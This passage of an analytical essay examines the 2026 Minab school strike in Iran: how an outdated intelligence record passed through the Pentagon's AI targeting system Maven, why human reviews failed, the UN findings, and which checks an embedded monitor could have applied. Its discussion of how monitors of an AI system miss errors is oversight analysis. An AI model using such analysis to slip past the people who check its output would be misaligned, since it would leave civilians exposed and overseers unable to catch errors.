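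In both air defense cases, the crews lacked a quick comparison with a source that did not share the error, such as the altitude figures on the Vincennes or another unit's identification of the Tornado. The lessons otherwise seem opposite, because the Vincennes crew should have relied more on the recorded track and the Patriot crews less on the software's label.

### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 with drone video. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, writes in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts were spending 16-hour days looking for small signs of a threat, and that engineers built software to alert them when something of interest appeared. The current Maven Smart System draws on more than 150 data inputs. Livingstone (2026) writes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that it also classifies targets, recommends weapons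 and assembles strike plans in near real time.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Maven in the war to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude, then still part of the system, helped pick out points of interest for intelligence officers but did not create targets directly.

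Stanley told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks and had cut targeting from days to seconds. He also said that the time needed to synchronize targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours, so the two claims presumably describe different steps. He gave no error rate, but even one wrong target in 1,000 would mean about 13 strikes on the wrong place. He did not mention Minab. He said the question was no longer whether the approach worked but how to extend it to three million users.

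### From an old label to the target list

Public knowledge of how the school became a target comes mainly from unnamed officials. Several of them had taken part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and described it to Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times republished the story. The Pentagon had not released its own report when the story appeared. Many news sites have since repeated Bloomberg's account, with little independent confirmation.

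Counts of the dead also differ. In March, UN and Iranian officials put the toll at 168 or more, and Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a later report by the Spanish news agency EFE in ABC Color, lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said at least 123 children died.

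The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The base was still less than 100 yards away. According to Amnesty International's study of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, the wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images showed separate entrances by 2017 and, in 2018, brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings.

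The Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building a legitimate military target, according to Just Security. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database that targeting staff use. Analysts looked at the building again in later years but did not update the main record, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

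The agency runs both that database and its intended replacement, and the switch is late. According to The Decoder, a spokesperson did not directly answer Bloomberg's questions about the flaws and the delay, and instead pointed to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

In late February 2026 the administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high-priority target for Central Command. Staff entered the Minab record into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report summarized by Human Rights Watch (2026).

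The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. But imagery of that age would date from around 2019, when commercial pictures already showed the soccer pitch. The imagery may have been older than reported or not detailed enough. It is also possible that the school was visible but officials did not recognize it because they expected a naval base. In that case, newer pictures alone might not have helped, and the site needed a reviewer who had not seen the old label.

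On this evidence, Maven passed on a false record that people had given it and did not misclassify the building itself. A monitor who compared the system's output with its input would therefore have found no fault.

### Many people and little time

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Just Security, this was ten times as many as staff could process before Maven. Preparing lists of proposed targets took hours in past conflicts, and officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

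Saving time did not have to reduce scrutiny, because staff could have used the extra hours to examine the targets. But the order for a massive opening attack used up that time by adding targets and bringing the deadline closer. Monitoring the software could not have changed that order. At most, a monitor could have shown the commander how many targets on the list had not been checked recently.

Several people normally handle a target before launch, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. This may create false confidence, because each can assume that an earlier one confirmed what the building was. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon's civilian protection center on targeting until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that outdated imagery is common in operations. He said targeters should treat it as a starting point, and called the strike a failure of basic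 targeting doctrine.

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but nobody has publicly explained why. Palantir denies that this task was its responsibility, and also told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Whatever the contract required, a person who thinks the software has checked the date of a record has less reason to check it. This resembles the errors of omission in the cockpit experiments, except that the staff expected a warning that Maven apparently could not yet give.

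Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot (Arab News, *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*). Humans probably made the final decision at Minab, and this did not protect the school. At a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

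The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission had called the hearing to examine accountability and the protection of civilians, according to its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Minab supports the witnesses' warning in one respect, which is that an approval adds little if the person giving it lacks the time or separate evidence to question the record. The case is weaker support for a general claim about AI, because a rushed officer with a paper list could have approved the same building.

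### The review that did not take place

Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one before the war. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Keeping all ten people would not have changed the result if commanders had still not shown them the target list. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Central Command refilled a handful of posts during the operations in Iran.

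The review was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. Reviewers would have mapped the civilian surroundings and looked for less dangerous ways to strike.

Nobody knows whether this would have saved the school. Signs of a school had been visible from above for eight years, and the reviewers' job was to look for such signs. But they might have worked from the same database, or never reached this site among more than 1,000 others. At two hours per target, ten people would need 25 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, and one person would need 250. If software had first selected the 100 sites with the oldest records, the team of ten could have reviewed them in two and a half days, and the one remaining person in 25.

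An embedded monitor of Maven would have faced the same numerical constraints. To catch this error, the monitor would have had to be at Central Command before the attack, see the draft target list, know when someone had last examined each building, and be able to order a recent image. Palantir's employees there had a different job, keeping the software running. The monitor probably would not have had access to the 2019 note, but the commercial images were not secret.

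It would also have helped if the monitor could put a single target on hold until someone checked it again. This is a much smaller power than the power to suspend Maven on the first day of a war. Removing one building from a list of 1,000 would hardly have weakened the attack.

A monitor that could only advise might have made no difference. In July, Just Security cited reporting that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If they did, the main problem was that nobody had to act on the warnings, and commanders could have bypassed a monitor's warning too. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described missed opportunities and excessive reliance on software, a different kind of failure. Only the Pentagon's records can settle whether the warnings existed.

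### Human error and AI error

Early accounts played down the role of AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common kind of human mistake in war. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. The later accounts add that staff relied too heavily on AI, but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that they do not show that an AI system chose to attack a school.

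An outdated database can lead to a fatal strike even without AI. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because CIA officers had mistaken the embassy's location for that of a Yugoslav arms agency. Databases that should have prevented the strike still listed the embassy at its old address. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the target and raised his concern by telephone, but could not stop the attack.

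The most plausible explanation of the Minab strike is that people made the original error and Maven made it harder to catch. Maven helped staff process far more targets in the time they had, and some of them thought it was also checking the intelligence. Calling the strike an AI failure would direct attention to the model, but a new model given the same record might well recommend the same building. Ordinary human error is also an incomplete explanation, because it leaves out why so many people had so little reason to recheck the target.

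### The UN findings and the American position

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. It said this failure "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reports. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike at Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to the Hindustan Times. The findings are not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

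The first conclusion follows the duty in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, and the public evidence supports it well because it would have been feasible to get a recent satellite image. "Beyond negligence" is harder for outsiders to judge. It suggests that someone disregarded a risk, whereas a planner who should have noticed the school but didn't would be negligent.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. It first denied striking the area, and President Trump blamed Iran without evidence, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). NPR has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible. Cooper linked the strike to an American attack in testimony in May, but in July Trump told Fox News he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

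The full investigation began in March. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon says it is still under way. The military also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to a CNN report summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth were planning to hold the investigation report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 27 November, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon still had not disclosed its conclusions.

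The House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. The Pentagon could delay the House deadline, however, because it decides when the investigation is complete.

The delay affects other commands as well as accountability. Tens of thousands of people there use Maven, and they cannot tell from press accounts which check failed at Central Command or whether their own staff skip it too. A short technical notice could warn them without naming anyone.

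### Checks added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence, look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from one unnamed person and includes no count of the flags, the false alarms or the bad records that the functions missed.

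The new functions can compare only the data that Maven receives. If an analyst's note remains in an unconnected system, the functions will miss it, as the staff did. Some targeting experts want the software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps, which are outside the military's own records, and send any conflict to a person, according to The Decoder. This check would work less well where maps are poor, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a conflict should prompt a closer look and not automatically remove the target.

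Staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence in February were wrong. Its new functions now do this in part, which could lead staff to check even less. A monitor could test how far staff can rely on these functions by inserting old records of buildings whose use has changed into a training copy of the target list, then counting how many the software flags and how many of the rest the staff notice.

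### The errors that nobody investigates

Investigators study errors that monitors failed to stop. If a reviewer at Central Command had asked for a new image in February and removed the school from the list, there would have been no UN report and probably no news article. Case reports therefore describe many failures by monitors and very few successes, even if successes are much more common.

For example, two commands might each hit one wrong building in a year. The first command's target list contained ten bad records, and a monitor caught nine. The second command had no monitor, and its list contained one bad record. An investigator who looked only at the two strikes might conclude that the monitor had made no difference.

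Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The 2019 note stands out because investigators now know what happened to the building. Analysts presumably write many notes about changes to sites, and most of those notes never matter. An investigator would need to know how many similar notes existed, and how many pointed to a real mistake, to judge whether staff should have noticed this one.

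Some prevented errors become public. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, did not report the alert as a confirmed strike. According to Arab News, he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles or more. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Petrov's reason for doubting the system did not depend on its data. But people remember his case because the stakes were extraordinary, so it cannot show how often ordinary officers doubt their systems.

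Comparing whole campaigns avoids some of these problems. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analyzed the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, which rose. However, the comparison cannot isolate the software's effect, because the United States loosened its rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, shortly before Project Maven began, and that change alone could have increased the harm.

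Records of prevented errors would be better evidence. Maven's new functions have reportedly caught anomalies, some of which may have been such errors. Central Command could list each anomaly, who confirmed it, what the building turned out to be and whether the target would otherwise have gone forward.
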